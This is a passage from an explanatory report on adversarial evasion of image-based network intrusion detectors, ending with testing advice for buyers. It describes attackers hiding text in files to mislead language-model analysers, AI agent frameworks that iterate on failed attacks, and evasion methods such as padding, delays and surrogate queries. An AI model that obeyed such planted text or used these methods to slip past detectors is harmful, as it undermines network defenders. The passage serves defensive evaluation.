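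The most effective of these techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. They work only on language models, which can mistake text in a file for an instruction. A ViT that classified the same bytes as a traffic image would process them as pixel values. The text might still change the classification, as any altered bytes might, but its meaning would have no effect. The Talos findings therefore show that attackers will add a simple trick against AI when they expect defenders to use it, but they provide no evidence that anyone has attacked an image-based intrusion detector.

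Other reports describe attackers who use language models themselves. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) summarises Microsoft's analysis of an intrusion at an internet provider, in which the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, a framework that plans and carries out attacks with AI agents. Seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the attacker was querying subscriber records, and by 13 minutes had placed remote-control scripts on three more servers. The FBI warned in November about a similar framework, ARTEX.

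Nothing in that account indicates that the agents computed perturbations or tried to fool a traffic classifier. But their speed leaves little time for an alert to wait in a queue, which strengthens the case for some automatic blocking. The agents also revised failed attempts without human help. When one probe of a database service failed, the software changed a packet offset from 26 to 28 bytes and lengthened the timeout from six to eight seconds. An attacker who could see a detector's verdicts could use the same kind of trial and error to search for traffic it misses.

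GAO reports a case in which attackers had such feedback. In June 2026, investigators described a test laboratory where several AI agents looked up attack techniques in security research, tried malicious code against different security products and reported the results. The agents were language models, and GAO does not say that any of the products used an image classifier. But if a vendor sold a ViT detector widely, attackers could test it privately in the same way. This makes it less safe to assume that evading a detector without computing gradients will remain too laborious for real intruders.

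### What NIST says about evasion

Vassilev and colleagues published the draft of NIST's new taxonomy on 9 November 2026. It covers evasion and describes ways to mitigate attacks and manage their consequences. However, NIST announced it as a report on attacks against AI agents, a change of focus, so it is not primarily guidance for network classifiers. The draft is open for comment until 18 December and may still change.

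The March 2025 edition discusses classifiers in detail and gives a pessimistic assessment of defences. NIST recounts that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then broke them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 defences. Tramèr also showed that detecting adversarial examples is in principle as hard as classifying them correctly, so adding a tamper detector does not avoid that difficulty.

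NIST names three approaches that have resisted attacks better: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which takes the most common verdict over many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification. All three require extra computation and tend to lower accuracy on ordinary data. In the example network, a defence that raised the false positive rate from 1% to 2% would add almost 100,000 false alarms a day. NIST therefore recommends measuring accuracy and robustness together, and having designers try to break their own defences.

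In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. For an operator, this means that passing a test before deployment is not enough.

### Tests to demand before deployment

A benchmark score is a poor basis for buying a detector. Campos repeated typical experiments under progressively stricter conditions and found a substantial gap between published results and the detectors' performance under more realistic assumptions. An operator should ask the vendor for the following tests or run them itself.

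1. A silent trial on the operator's own network. The detector should process live traffic for several weeks without blocking anything, at the threshold the operator intends to use. The results should give false alarms per day as well as percentages. Shah and colleagues found only modest gains when they applied transformers to a dataset other than the one used for training, so results from another network are weak evidence.

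2. Enough test attacks to support the claimed recall. If a detector catches all of *n* independent attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of 99% recall therefore takes about 300 attacks without a single miss. Three hundred copies of one scan would not count, because the detector is likely to catch or miss them all together.

3. A comparison with simpler methods on the same traffic, including the rules the organisation already uses. Shah and colleagues increased a transformer from 0.65 million to 3.38 million parameters without any measurable gain in accuracy, while grouping flows by communication session more than doubled its macro F1 score. A buyer should therefore ask how the system groups traffic before asking how large the model is.

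4. Evasion with real packets. Testers should begin with blind changes, such as padding, delays, a different time-to-live value and different source ports. They should then search with a surrogate or with queries, and finally attack with full knowledge of the detector and its defences. Each altered attack should run against a test machine while the detector watches the same traffic. Only attacks that both achieve their purpose and escape detection count as evasions.

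5. Induced false alarms, if the system will block traffic. Testers should try forged and shared addresses and record how many legitimate users lose access, and for how long. Blocks that expire automatically, and a list of essential addresses that only a person can block, would limit the harm. An intruder who took over a listed machine would benefit from the exemption, so the list should be short.

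6. A test of the whole defence with the ViT switched off. Repeating the successful evasions in this state shows which of them the other layers catch. Any attack that passes everything marks a gap that the operator should close with another control before relying on the detector.

7. Tests of the exact version that will run. Vendors often store a model's numbers with less precision so that it fits on a small device. NIST warns that this can introduce additional weaknesses, so results for the full-precision model may not apply.

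The operator should repeat the main tests after every retraining and after any change to the software that builds the images. A new version of that software could reorder or rescale the features, leaving the unchanged model to classify images unlike those it was trained on. Reusing a fixed set of attacks shows whether recall has fallen, and adding newly discovered disguises keeps the set current.
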